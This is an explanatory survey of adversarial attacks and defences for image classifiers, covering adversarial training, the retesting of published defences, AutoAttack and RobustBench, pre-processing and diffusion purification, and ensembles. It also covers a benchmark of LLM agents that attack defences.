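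PGD seems to be a good enough attack for the purpose. In each test of this, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. The team therefore conjectured that attacks using only gradients would not find much worse perturbations than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD would resist those attacks too. The tests can't rule out a few isolated, much worse perturbations that PGD never reaches.

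The conjecture has held up well so far. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% with their own attacks, and RobustBench now lists the method at 44.0%. Athalye and colleagues believe the method does not obfuscate gradients, because gradient-based attacks succeed against it on many images and its designers had already run all the checks for warning signs. The original claim also survived because it was modest. Mądry and colleagues had attacked their network hard before publishing and called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

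However, training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited robustness under other norms, as Athalye and colleagues point out.

### Three studies of published defences

Three later studies help show whether distillation was an unlucky case, because each tested a group of defences with attacks designed for each defence. They are *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), the 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020).

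| Study | Defences attacked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | Ten detectors from seven papers | All evaded: five added no robustness, three added a little, two helped only on simple datasets |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | Nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without certificates | Seven relied on obfuscated gradients: six failed completely, one partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | Thirteen defences, nearly all already tested with adaptive attacks | All circumvented |

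Carlini and Wagner tested the ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on the subject against attackers with different knowledge. One attacker did not know that a detector existed, which the survey calls a grey-box attack. Another knew everything about the detector, and a third knew how the defender had trained it but not its parameters. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, even against the attacker who was unaware of them. On CIFAR-10, the images that evaded the detectors looked no different from the originals.

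Athalye and colleagues took their nine defences from the papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Six of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients ended with accuracies between 0% and 9%. The seventh, Defense-GAN, kept 55% accuracy on MNIST, the easiest dataset. The two defences whose claims held up were both forms of adversarial training. One was Mądry and colleagues' method, and the other had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the usual budget. Mądry and colleagues' network keeps more than 70% at that budget.

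Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They selected thirteen defences that had passed review at three major conferences, each illustrating a different idea. Their attacks lowered the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended or baseline network. They contacted all the designers before publication. One team did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

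The failures in the 2020 study had several causes:

- Some designers reused an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without fitting it to their own.
- Others tested only part of the defence, for instance by leaving out a pre-processing step.
- Some attacks tried to maximise a quantity that was a poor stand-in for misclassification, so that even perfect optimisation might not have caused an error.
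- Some used too few steps or an unsuitable search method.
- Several designers combined their idea with adversarial training but used a weak attack to train, and often got a less robust network than adversarial training alone would have given.

Tramèr and colleagues exposed these problems with known tools, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

These counts don't show how often defences fail in general, because none of the studies drew a random sample. An attacker also has the easier job, since one successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. Still, the thirteen defences in the 2020 study had been through peer review and adaptive testing. Their failure is strong evidence that a designer's own adaptive test, though necessary, is not enough.

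Published results therefore deserve different amounts of trust:

- Certificates, such as those from randomised smoothing, deserve the most.
- Without a certificate, the best evidence is robust accuracy under a white-box, adaptive attack by people who did not design the defence.
- An adaptive test by the designers gives a provisional figure, which others may well lower.
- A test with standard attacks only, or with an attacker who does not know the defence, supports a claim about those attacks and that attacker. This can be useful where real attackers have little access, but it is poor evidence about anyone else.

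### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and results from different papers are hard to compare when each paper uses its own attack. AutoAttack is a standard minimum test. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD with different losses, an attack called FAB that searches for the smallest perturbation causing an error, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The settings are the same for every classifier, so a tester cannot weaken the attack by choosing them badly. Some attacks fail badly on certain classifiers, so using several helps. In Croce and Hein's tests, at least one of the four always worked well.

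*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench. However, AutoAttack is not adaptive, since it uses the same four attacks against every defence. RobustBench's leaderboard therefore has a second column for the best known robust accuracy, which includes the results of any stronger attack, and flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

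An April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows gaps between the two columns for some defences. MeanSparse adds an operation to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues, and appears to raise its robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%, the highest figure on the list. A version of PGD that accounts for the added operation reduces this to 73.1%, slightly below the figure for the original network. A defence based on differential equations drops from 71.3% to 64.2%, and another, k-winners-take-all, drops from 18.5% to 7.4%. The designers of k-winners-take-all intended it to mask gradients, and it was among the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues circumvented.

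The best known figure is more than half a point below AutoAttack's in only four of the 98 entries. Most entries are variants of adversarial training, for which a good standard attack may be enough. But the small gap may also mean that nobody has designed attacks specifically for most of these networks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they studied. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) takes a middle course by using a program to choose which standard attacks to combine, instead of fixing the set by hand.

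### How robust are the best classifiers?

The best entries for each year on the same copy of the leaderboard show the progress of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. No entry from 2022 beat the best entry from 2021.

| Year of publication | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
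| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In the later networks, accuracy on clean images rose along with robust accuracy. Much of the progress came from larger networks and more training images. The top-ranked network was trained on 300 million synthetic images, whereas the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 real ones, and its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The method is still recognisably Mądry and colleagues' min-max training, with ten PGD steps and a loss that balances clean against robust accuracy.

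*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks this network first. That may reflect gaps in the leaderboard more than a lack of progress in research, because the April copy has no entries published after 2024.

Further scaling looks unpromising. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on synthetic datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitted a formula for the loss:

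loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants, two of which (B and E) depend on how realistic the images are. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not, so the formula implies a ceiling on robust accuracy, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%. Getting close to it would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. This forecast is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data, and a better training method could change it.

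The test itself may partly limit how high robust accuracy can go. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that people would score only about 90% on a full attacked test set, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer look like their original class. A classifier that gives such an image a different label is hardly making an error. A robust accuracy of 74% is therefore closer to human performance than it looks, though still well short of it.

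Results are weaker on datasets with more classes. Bunzel found that the 30 defended ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench average 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget. Their clean accuracy is on average 8.5 points lower than that of undefended networks of the same design. On CIFAR-100, which has small images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes, 38 classifiers average 66.6% clean and 32.1% robust accuracy at 8/255, and lose about 17 points of clean accuracy. Adversarial training has made classifiers substantially harder to fool, but the average defended ImageNet classifier still misclassifies more than half of the test images when the attacker has full knowledge of it.

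### Can AI agents do the testing?

Adaptive tests are important but laborious, so automating them would help. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well AI agents built on large language models can do this. An agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce images that fool the defence. Scoring is simple because a program can run the defence on those images and count the errors.

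The collection began with 612,495 research papers. Automatic and manual filtering left 211 diverse defences with public code, but most of these did not run after a few hours of work, often because they depended on outdated software. That left 46 papers and 51 implementations. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check many published defences, though Carlini and colleagues stress that a paper is not necessarily wrong because its code fails to run. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible.

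The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Success on one did not predict success on the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 75% and 79% of the exercises, but 13% and 30% of the real implementations. Much of the difficulty seems to have been in understanding untidy research code. These results date from mid-2025, and the improvement from one model to the next suggests that later agents would break more.

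The 37% figure does not estimate how many published defences are weak. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so a successful attack in the benchmark does not necessarily mean the original method is weak. Some defences also had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not improve its results much. When an agent failed, the cause may have been its own limits rather than the defence's strength. Agents can already find some weak defences cheaply, so they are useful as an early check before a human expert spends time on an adaptive attack.

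## Can pre-processing remove the perturbation?

Pre-processing changes the image and, unlike adversarial training, leaves the classifier alone. The system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x), where f is the classifier and g is the transformation. The transformation has to work even when the attacker knows g and designs a perturbation to survive it, and most published transformations have not. Diffusion purification, which partly rebuilds the image with an image-generating network, has done better than the others, but most later tests have found its robustness to be about a third or more below the reported figures.

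### Rounding, compressing and rebuilding the image

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet photographs:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from a 224-by-224 image, enlarges each one to full size and averages the classifier's predictions.
- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of eight levels (3 bits) instead of the usual 256.
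- JPEG compression, here at quality 75 out of 100, discards fine detail.
- Total variance minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and builds a smooth image that roughly agrees with them.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5-by-5 patches of clean photographs. For each position it finds the most similar patches in a database of a million and uses one of them.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to the nearest of a few levels, which can remove a perturbation or enlarge it. Eight levels spread evenly over the range 0–255 lie about 36.4 apart, at 0, 36, 73, 109 and so on. Suppose an attacker raises a pixel value by 8, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A value of 100 becomes 108, and both round to 109, so the change vanishes. A value of 90 becomes 98, but 90 rounds to 73 and 98 rounds to 109, so the change grows from 8 to 36.

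If pixel values are spread evenly between the levels, about 22% of them (8/36.4) cross a rounding threshold. Each moves by 36.4, so the average change is still 8. Rounding therefore concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels without shrinking it on average. This can disrupt a perturbation that relies on many small changes adding up, but an attacker who knows the levels can choose pixels close to a threshold.

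Total variance minimisation does smooth small changes away. It looks for the image z that minimises

‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for kept pixels and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so the first term penalises disagreement only at the kept pixels. TV(z) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ, set to 0.03, controls how much smoothness counts.

Guo and colleagues first tested an attacker who knew the classifier but not the transformation. Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy fell from 76% on clean images to almost zero on attacked ones in most cases. Cropping restored accuracy to 40–60%, and total variance minimisation and quilting restored it to 30–40%. Retraining the classifier on transformed images helped a great deal, and with quilting the retrained network withstood 80–90% of the attacks. However, the attacked images were made for the original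 network, so this test measured how well the attacks transferred to the retrained one.

When the attacker could craft images on the retrained network itself but still did not know the transformation, the best defences classified at most about half of those images correctly. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG gave little protection. The other three defences lowered accuracy on clean images to between 65% and 70%.

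Guo and colleagues expected total variance minimisation and quilting to be the strongest methods because both make random choices and are hard to differentiate. They thought a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, would be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it. Their argument therefore relied on gradient masking, in which the attacker lacks a usable gradient.

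### Attacking through the transformation

Later that year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated all five transformations with two techniques.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no usable gradient. The attacker runs the image through the real transformation and the classifier, then computes the gradient as if the transformation had done nothing:

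∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

BPDA works because a transformation that preserves the picture returns almost the same image, g(x) ≈ x. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. The property that makes pre-processing usable on clean images also makes it easy to attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that simple filters and JPEG stay close to the identity on clean images, which is why BPDA works well against them.

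Attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT) against pre-processing that makes random choices. They draw many random versions of the transformation, compute a gradient for each, and follow the average gradient. The resulting perturbation has to work for most random choices instead of one.

Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations kept accuracy above 60% at a small perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA and EOT to reduce this to 0% at the same budget, and every image received the wrong label they had chosen. They note that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it selects patches.

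The gap between informed and uninformed attackers also appears outside ordinary classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that look at images of web-shop pages. When the attacker did not know the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. An adaptive attack lowered these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are well outside its margins of error.

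BPDA also defeated thermometer encoding, which writes each pixel value as a series of ones and zeros. The encoding's designers wanted to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial images. Without adversarial training, the defence kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the designers' own attack, which they had built for encoded inputs. Athalye and colleagues replaced each digit's jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp when computing gradients, and their attack cut accuracy to 1% with only about half the usual perturbation budget. The version with adversarial training was weaker than adversarial training alone because the designers had trained it against their own weak attack.

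### Feature Squeezing: comparing instead of repairing

The same transformations can serve as a detector. A clean photograph should keep its label after mild rounding or smoothing, but an adversarial one may lose its wrong label if the change disrupts the perturbation. Feature Squeezing, a reactive defence by Weilin Xu and colleagues, uses this difference. As Machado and colleagues describe it, the system works as follows:

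1. It makes one copy of the image with fewer colour levels and another with spatial smoothing, which blends each pixel with its neighbours.
2. It runs the original and both copies through the classifier.
3. It compares the class probabilities for the original with those for each copy by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences.
4. If a distance exceeds a preset threshold, it flags the image as adversarial and discards it.

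A classifier with three classes might give a clean image probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and a squeezed copy 0.86, 0.10 and 0.04. The L1 distance between them, which can be at most 2, is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. Squeezing an adversarial image might change the probabilities from 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 to 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05, a distance of 1.40. A threshold of 1 would separate these two images.

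Xu and colleagues use two kinds of squeezing to target different perturbations. Reducing the colour levels is meant to remove small changes spread over many pixels, and smoothing is meant to remove large changes to a few pixels.

This kind of detector has an advantage over repair because the squeezed copy only needs a prediction clearly different from the original's, not the correct label. But some clean images also change class when squeezed, causing false positives. The threshold therefore has to allow for the classifier's sensitivity to rounding and blurring.

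To avoid detection, an attacker who knows the squeezers needs an image that gets similar wrong probabilities before and after squeezing. They can add the L1 distance to the attack's loss and use BPDA to approximate the gradient of the rounding step. He et al. (2017) showed that combining the two squeezers does not stop such an attacker.

### How much does randomness add?

Random resizing and padding, by Cihang Xie and colleagues, relies almost entirely on unpredictability. It enlarges a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330 pixels, then places it at random within a black 331-by-331 frame. The picture stays intact, but the attacker cannot know which of the 12,528 combinations of size and position will be used.

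In Xie and colleagues' tests, the strongest attack used a small, fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8% on images the classifier had originally labelled correctly. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT, sampling the combinations instead of listing them, and reduced accuracy to 0% with a perturbation of about 8/255. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong in all ten random trials.

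Many researchers concluded that EOT was necessary against random defences, and some responded by adding more randomness. One such defence, BaRT, draws on 25 kinds of transformation with random settings, and it took three years for anyone to break it. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked how much work the randomness was really doing. They repeated earlier attacks without EOT, using one random draw per step:

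| Defence | Gradients computed with EOT | Success | Gradients computed without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |

Ordinary attacks worked because they take many steps, each with a different random draw, so the errors largely average out. With a suitable step size and enough steps, the attacks did not need to average over several draws at each step. The original defences had looked strong partly because nobody had tuned a standard attack properly.

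EOT did help against a defence with more randomness. When Gao and colleagues added strong Gaussian noise to ImageNet images, a targeted attack with ten draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of them. An attack with one draw per step and the same total number of gradient computations succeeded on 34.8%.

#### Robustness against invariance

Strong randomness also makes the classifier less accurate on clean images. Defenders usually respond by training the classifier on randomly transformed images until the transformation no longer changes its predictions, a property called invariance. But if the transformation doesn't change the predictions, it can't protect the classifier from adversarial images.

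Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off in a simple model. Each "image" is a single number, drawn from a bell curve around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds a random number that averages 1, and the attacker may move the input by up to ε. With ε = 0.5 and a variance of 1 for the added number, their formulas give these results:

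| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random number added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Threshold moved to suit the defence | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 69% | 82% |

The defence lowers robust accuracy, counted over all inputs. It seems to help in the last column, the measure Gao and colleagues use, because a larger share of the answers that were correct before the attack stays correct, but the defence also leaves fewer correct answers before the attack. Retraining and voting restore the clean accuracy but remove the apparent benefit.

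Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, when they used up to six of BaRT's transformations and fine-tuned the classifier on transformed images. Accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, but the attack success rate approached 100%. Guo and colleagues had found that retraining made their transformations much more effective, but their attacker did not know about the transformations. Retraining can therefore help against such an attacker but remove the protection against one who knows about them.

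The proof covers only the simple model, and the experiments cover two kinds of defence, so these results do not rule out every use of randomness. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for random choices that force an attacker to solve several independent problems at once. They also note that added noise remains useful for issuing certificates.

### Projecting onto natural images

Some defences clean an image with a generative model, which learns to produce images like those in its training set. The defender assumes that adversarial images lie slightly outside the set of natural images and uses the model to find a natural image close to the input. This is more selective than rounding or resizing, which use no information about what natural images look like.

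Defense-GAN uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). It has a generator G, which turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and a second network that learns to tell G's images from real ones. Given an input image x, the defence searches for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x.

However, the generator can produce adversarial images itself. Athalye and colleagues found values of z for which G(z) closely resembled an original MNIST digit but received the wrong label. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave such an image unchanged, because the generator can already produce it, and the attack would succeed. The real defence searches imperfectly and often returns a different image, which disrupts this attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The defence's success on the other 55% therefore depends partly on an inaccurate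 search, which is a poor basis for protection.

PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so assigns a probability to the whole image. The defence goes through the input's pixels and replaces each with the most probable value within a small range. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of about 8/255 with an ordinarily trained classifier. It considered a full attack impractical because gradients vanish on their way back through so many predictions. BPDA avoids backpropagating through the PixelCNN, and it reduced accuracy to 9%. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not make that network more robust.

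### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models generate better images than the models behind Defense-GAN and PixelDefend. During training, an algorithm adds increasing amounts of noise to real images, and a network learns to reverse the process. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a defence that uses this process to clean images. It adds noise to mask the perturbation, then removes both.

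The procedure has three steps:

1. Add noise to the input x′ up to a chosen level t*, using x(t*) = √α · x′ + √(1 − α) · n. Here n is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* goes from 0 to 1.
2. Remove the noise gradually. At each small step, the network estimates the direction in which images with that amount of noise become more probable. The algorithm moves the image in that direction, adds a little fresh noise and repeats until it reaches t = 0.
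3. Pass the result to the ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. On the usual noise schedule, this multiplies the image by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models normally store pixel values between −1 and 1, so that standard deviation is about 41 of 255 brightness steps, or about five times the attacker's limit of 8.

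The choice of t* is a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and adversarial images grow closer as noise increases, which favours a large t*, but too much noise destroys the object the classifier has to recognise. Their second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound starts at the size of the perturbation and grows with t*, so it limits the damage done by purification but does not prove that the perturbation is removed, which has to be shown by tests.

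Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 images from each dataset and compared it with adversarial training on networks of the same design, without extra training data:

| Dataset and budget | DiffPure, clean | DiffPure, robust | Best adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 89.0% | 70.6% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 67.8% | 40.9% | 37.9% |

Randomness accounted for much of the CIFAR-10 result. When Nie and colleagues made the reverse process deterministic by removing its noise, robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. It could also mean that the random version was harder to test, and later work largely supports this explanation.

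### Retesting diffusion purification

A single purification runs a large network many times, and storing every intermediate result to compute the gradient takes more memory than most researchers have. Many instead used BPDA, which treats the purifier as if it did nothing. This gives poor gradients because diffusion changes even clean images substantially. *Shared Vulnerabilities* confirms this mismatch, and Lee and Kim (2023) measured its effect in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, where BPDA left DiffPure with 81.5% accuracy, far more than stronger attacks did.

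Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients directly through a shortened purification process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. With PGD and EOT, this reduced robust accuracy from 74.4% under the adjoint method to 46.8%.

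Measured accuracy also depended on the attack. With the shortened process, accuracy was still 63.6% under AutoAttack, and Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT for this kind of defence. They also tested GDMP, a related purifier that uses the input image to guide denoising. Its accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA but 24.1% under their attack.

Other teams reached similar conclusions using different methods. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported 46.9% for DiffPure. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients by recalculating intermediate results when needed and reported 56.0%. *ADBM* (2024) also used full gradients and reported 45.8%.

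*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then found faults in the code behind earlier tests. Rounding errors, for instance, could make the forward and backward calculations use slightly different noise levels. Earlier attacks had also averaged too few random draws, and some had ignored the gradients that pass through GDMP's guidance. After correcting these problems, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu measured 48.1% for DiffPure when purifying each final image once.

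#### One purification or several?

Testing a randomised defence only once per image can make it look safer than it is. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly until one random purification fails. If each purification has a 10% chance of giving the wrong label, the chance of at least one error in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Resubmitting an image does not help against a classifier without randomness, because it gives the same answer every time.

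Kassis and colleagues therefore also counted an image as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly after all ten purifications. Under this rule, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 17.2%. Since 89.1% of clean images passed the same test, the strictness of the rule alone cannot explain the low figure.

They propose a simple improvement, which is to purify each image several times and take a majority vote. With ten purifications, this raised robust accuracy to 39.5%. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 compare as follows:

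| Test of DiffPure | How an image counts | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | One purification | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | One purification | 46.8% |
| *DiffAttack* | One purification | 46.9% |
| *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* | One purification | 56.0% |
| *ADBM* | One purification | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | One purification | 48.1% |
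| Kassis and colleagues | All ten purifications correct | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Majority vote of ten | 39.5% |

Differences of a few points mean little, because the tests used different settings and usually only a few hundred images, but the overall drop is much too large to explain that way. With one purification, DiffPure is about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' original network and far less robust than the best adversarially trained networks, so it no longer has its claimed advantage over adversarial training.

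The fair scoring rule depends on the application. A login system can block someone after a few failed attempts, so ten tries may be more than an attacker would get. A spam filter usually cannot do this, so the attacker may get many more than ten. If the defender uses majority voting, the result of the vote is what should be scored, although each extra purification takes more computation.

#### Why can an attacker steer the purifier?

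The original argument for DiffPure assumes that the denoising network pulls images back towards natural ones. Kassis and colleagues object that this network can also be attacked. An attacker can use gradients computed through the whole system to change the input so that the denoising steps produce an image the classifier gets wrong. Their theorem describes what such an attack optimises, but not how often it succeeds, so the measured accuracies are the stronger evidence.

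*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that purifiers rarely restore the response that the clean image would have produced. More often they smooth the perturbation or redirect its effect, which leaves something an attacker can exploit.

Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack for the majority-vote version. Ordinary perturbations change neighbouring pixels in different directions, and the added noise easily masks these fine patterns. Their attack uses adjustable filters to change many neighbouring pixels smoothly, and these changes survive the noise better. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. These figures are not directly comparable with the results at 8/255, because the attack limits changes by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm.

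#### Revised purifiers

Researchers who favour purification have responded to the weaker results mainly by developing new versions. Lee and Kim purify the image several times, varying the amount of noise between rounds, and report that this is considerably more robust than earlier diffusion defences in their own tests. *NADD* (2026) argues that earlier methods kept the noise too low in order to preserve the image, and that this limited their resistance to strong attacks.

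However, *ADBM* found that DiffPure's robustness kept rising with more noising steps while its clean accuracy kept falling. Nie and colleagues had seen robust accuracy rise at first and then fall as the noise began to destroy the image's content. A new purifier may improve this trade-off, but showing this requires testing it against attacks that use accurate gradients and repeated purifications because, as *Keep It Real* (2025) notes, making gradients difficult to compute does not amount to genuine robustness.

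### Where pre-processing is useful

Pre-processing still has practical advantages, even though the strongest claims for it have failed. A defender can put a transformation in front of an existing classifier without retraining it, and can reuse the transformation with other classifiers. For someone who cannot retrain the classifier, the relevant comparison is between pre-processing and no defence.

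Pre-processing also does not depend on the attack used in training. Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a network trained against L∞ perturbations. Under an L2 attack, DiffPure kept 70.9% accuracy and the trained network 19.2%. Under an attack that slightly shifts parts of the image, the figures were 55.0% and 4.8%. DiffPure's figures are probably too high, since they rely on the same adjoint gradients as the original headline result, but the trained network does perform poorly against perturbations outside those it was trained on.

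Purification works best against an attacker who doesn't know about it. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) ran AutoAttack on an ordinary ImageNet classifier, then purified the resulting images. DiffPure restored much of the lost accuracy. The attack never computed gradients through the purifier, so the result applies only to adversarial images made without accounting for purification.

The choice between methods often depends on speed and the loss of clean accuracy. JPEG compression is fast, and in the web-shop test it lowered clean accuracy by only 3.0 percentage points. Diffusion purification takes time in proportion to the amount of noise, and Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use and unable to handle corruptions of an image's colours.

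Keeping the transformation secret can keep it effective for longer, particularly if the attacker can submit only a few images. Gao and colleagues note that random transformations then make it harder to find an image that fools the system consistently. An attacker who can submit more images may work out which transformation the system applies and simulate it on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing the set of transformations.

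## Does combining several classifiers help?

A defender can use several classifiers instead of one, in the hope that an image made to fool one of them will not fool the rest. Researchers have tried four main designs:

- Voting: every classifier labels the image, and the system returns the most common label or averages the probabilities.
- Specialists with rejection: some classifiers learn only a subset of the classes, and the system rejects an image on which they disagree.
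- Random choice: the system draws one classifier at random for each image, so the attacker does not know which one will answer.
- Ensemble adversarial training: the defender trains one classifier on adversarial images made for other models. The other models take no part in classifying new images.

### Do the classifiers make the same errors?

Suppose three classifiers each mislabel 20% of a set of attacked images. If their errors are independent, exactly two of them are wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6% of the images and all three on 0.2³ = 0.8%, so a majority vote fails on 10.4%. If the same images fool all three, the vote fails on 20%. Voting can even do worse than a single classifier. If every image that fools any classifier fools exactly two, the vote fails on 30%.

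The same assumptions give these failure rates for the other designs that use several classifiers:

| System | Independent errors | Same images fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 20% | 20% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 20% |
| Rejection unless all three agree | at most 0.8% | 20% |
| Random choice, one attempt | 20% | 20% |
| Random choice, unlimited attempts | 48.8% | 20% |

Choosing a classifier at random does not lower the average failure rate. Independent errors help an attacker who can keep resubmitting an image, as with random purification. Rejection looks best, but it also turns away legitimate users. If three classifiers each mislabel 5% of clean images independently, at least one is wrong on 14.3% of them, so the system would reject about one legitimate image in seven.

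The benefit of voting or rejection therefore depends on transfer. But these sums treat the attacked images as fixed, and an attacker who knows all the classifiers can look for a perturbation that fools them together:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of Σ_k L_k(x + δ, y)

L_k is the loss of classifier k. Images made to fool one classifier may rarely fool another, even when a different perturbation within the budget would fool both. Low transfer is therefore good evidence that the ensemble resists an attacker who targets one model, but weaker evidence that it resists one who targets them all.

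### Training for diversity

Even a simple ensemble seems to help a little against ordinary attacks. *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) summarises an earlier comparison of ensembles whose members differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training data. All of them beat single classifiers on adversarial images. The paper also reports that robustness correlates strongly with the "double fault" measure, the share of images that two classifiers both get wrong.

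Some defenders therefore train the members to differ. Pang, Xu and colleagues proposed one way to do this, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). Because accurate classifiers have to agree on the correct class, ADP encourages them to differ only in the probabilities they give the other classes. For a picture of a cat, one network might give most of its remaining probability to "dog" and another to "frog". A perturbation that pushes the first network towards "dog" is then less likely to have the same effect on the second.

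To measure this, ADP removes the correct class from each network's output and treats the remaining probabilities as a vector. It then computes the squared volume that the vectors span, which is zero if two of them point the same way and largest if all are at right angles. Training rewards a larger volume. Since probabilities cannot be negative, the vectors are at right angles only when the networks spread their remaining probability over entirely different classes.

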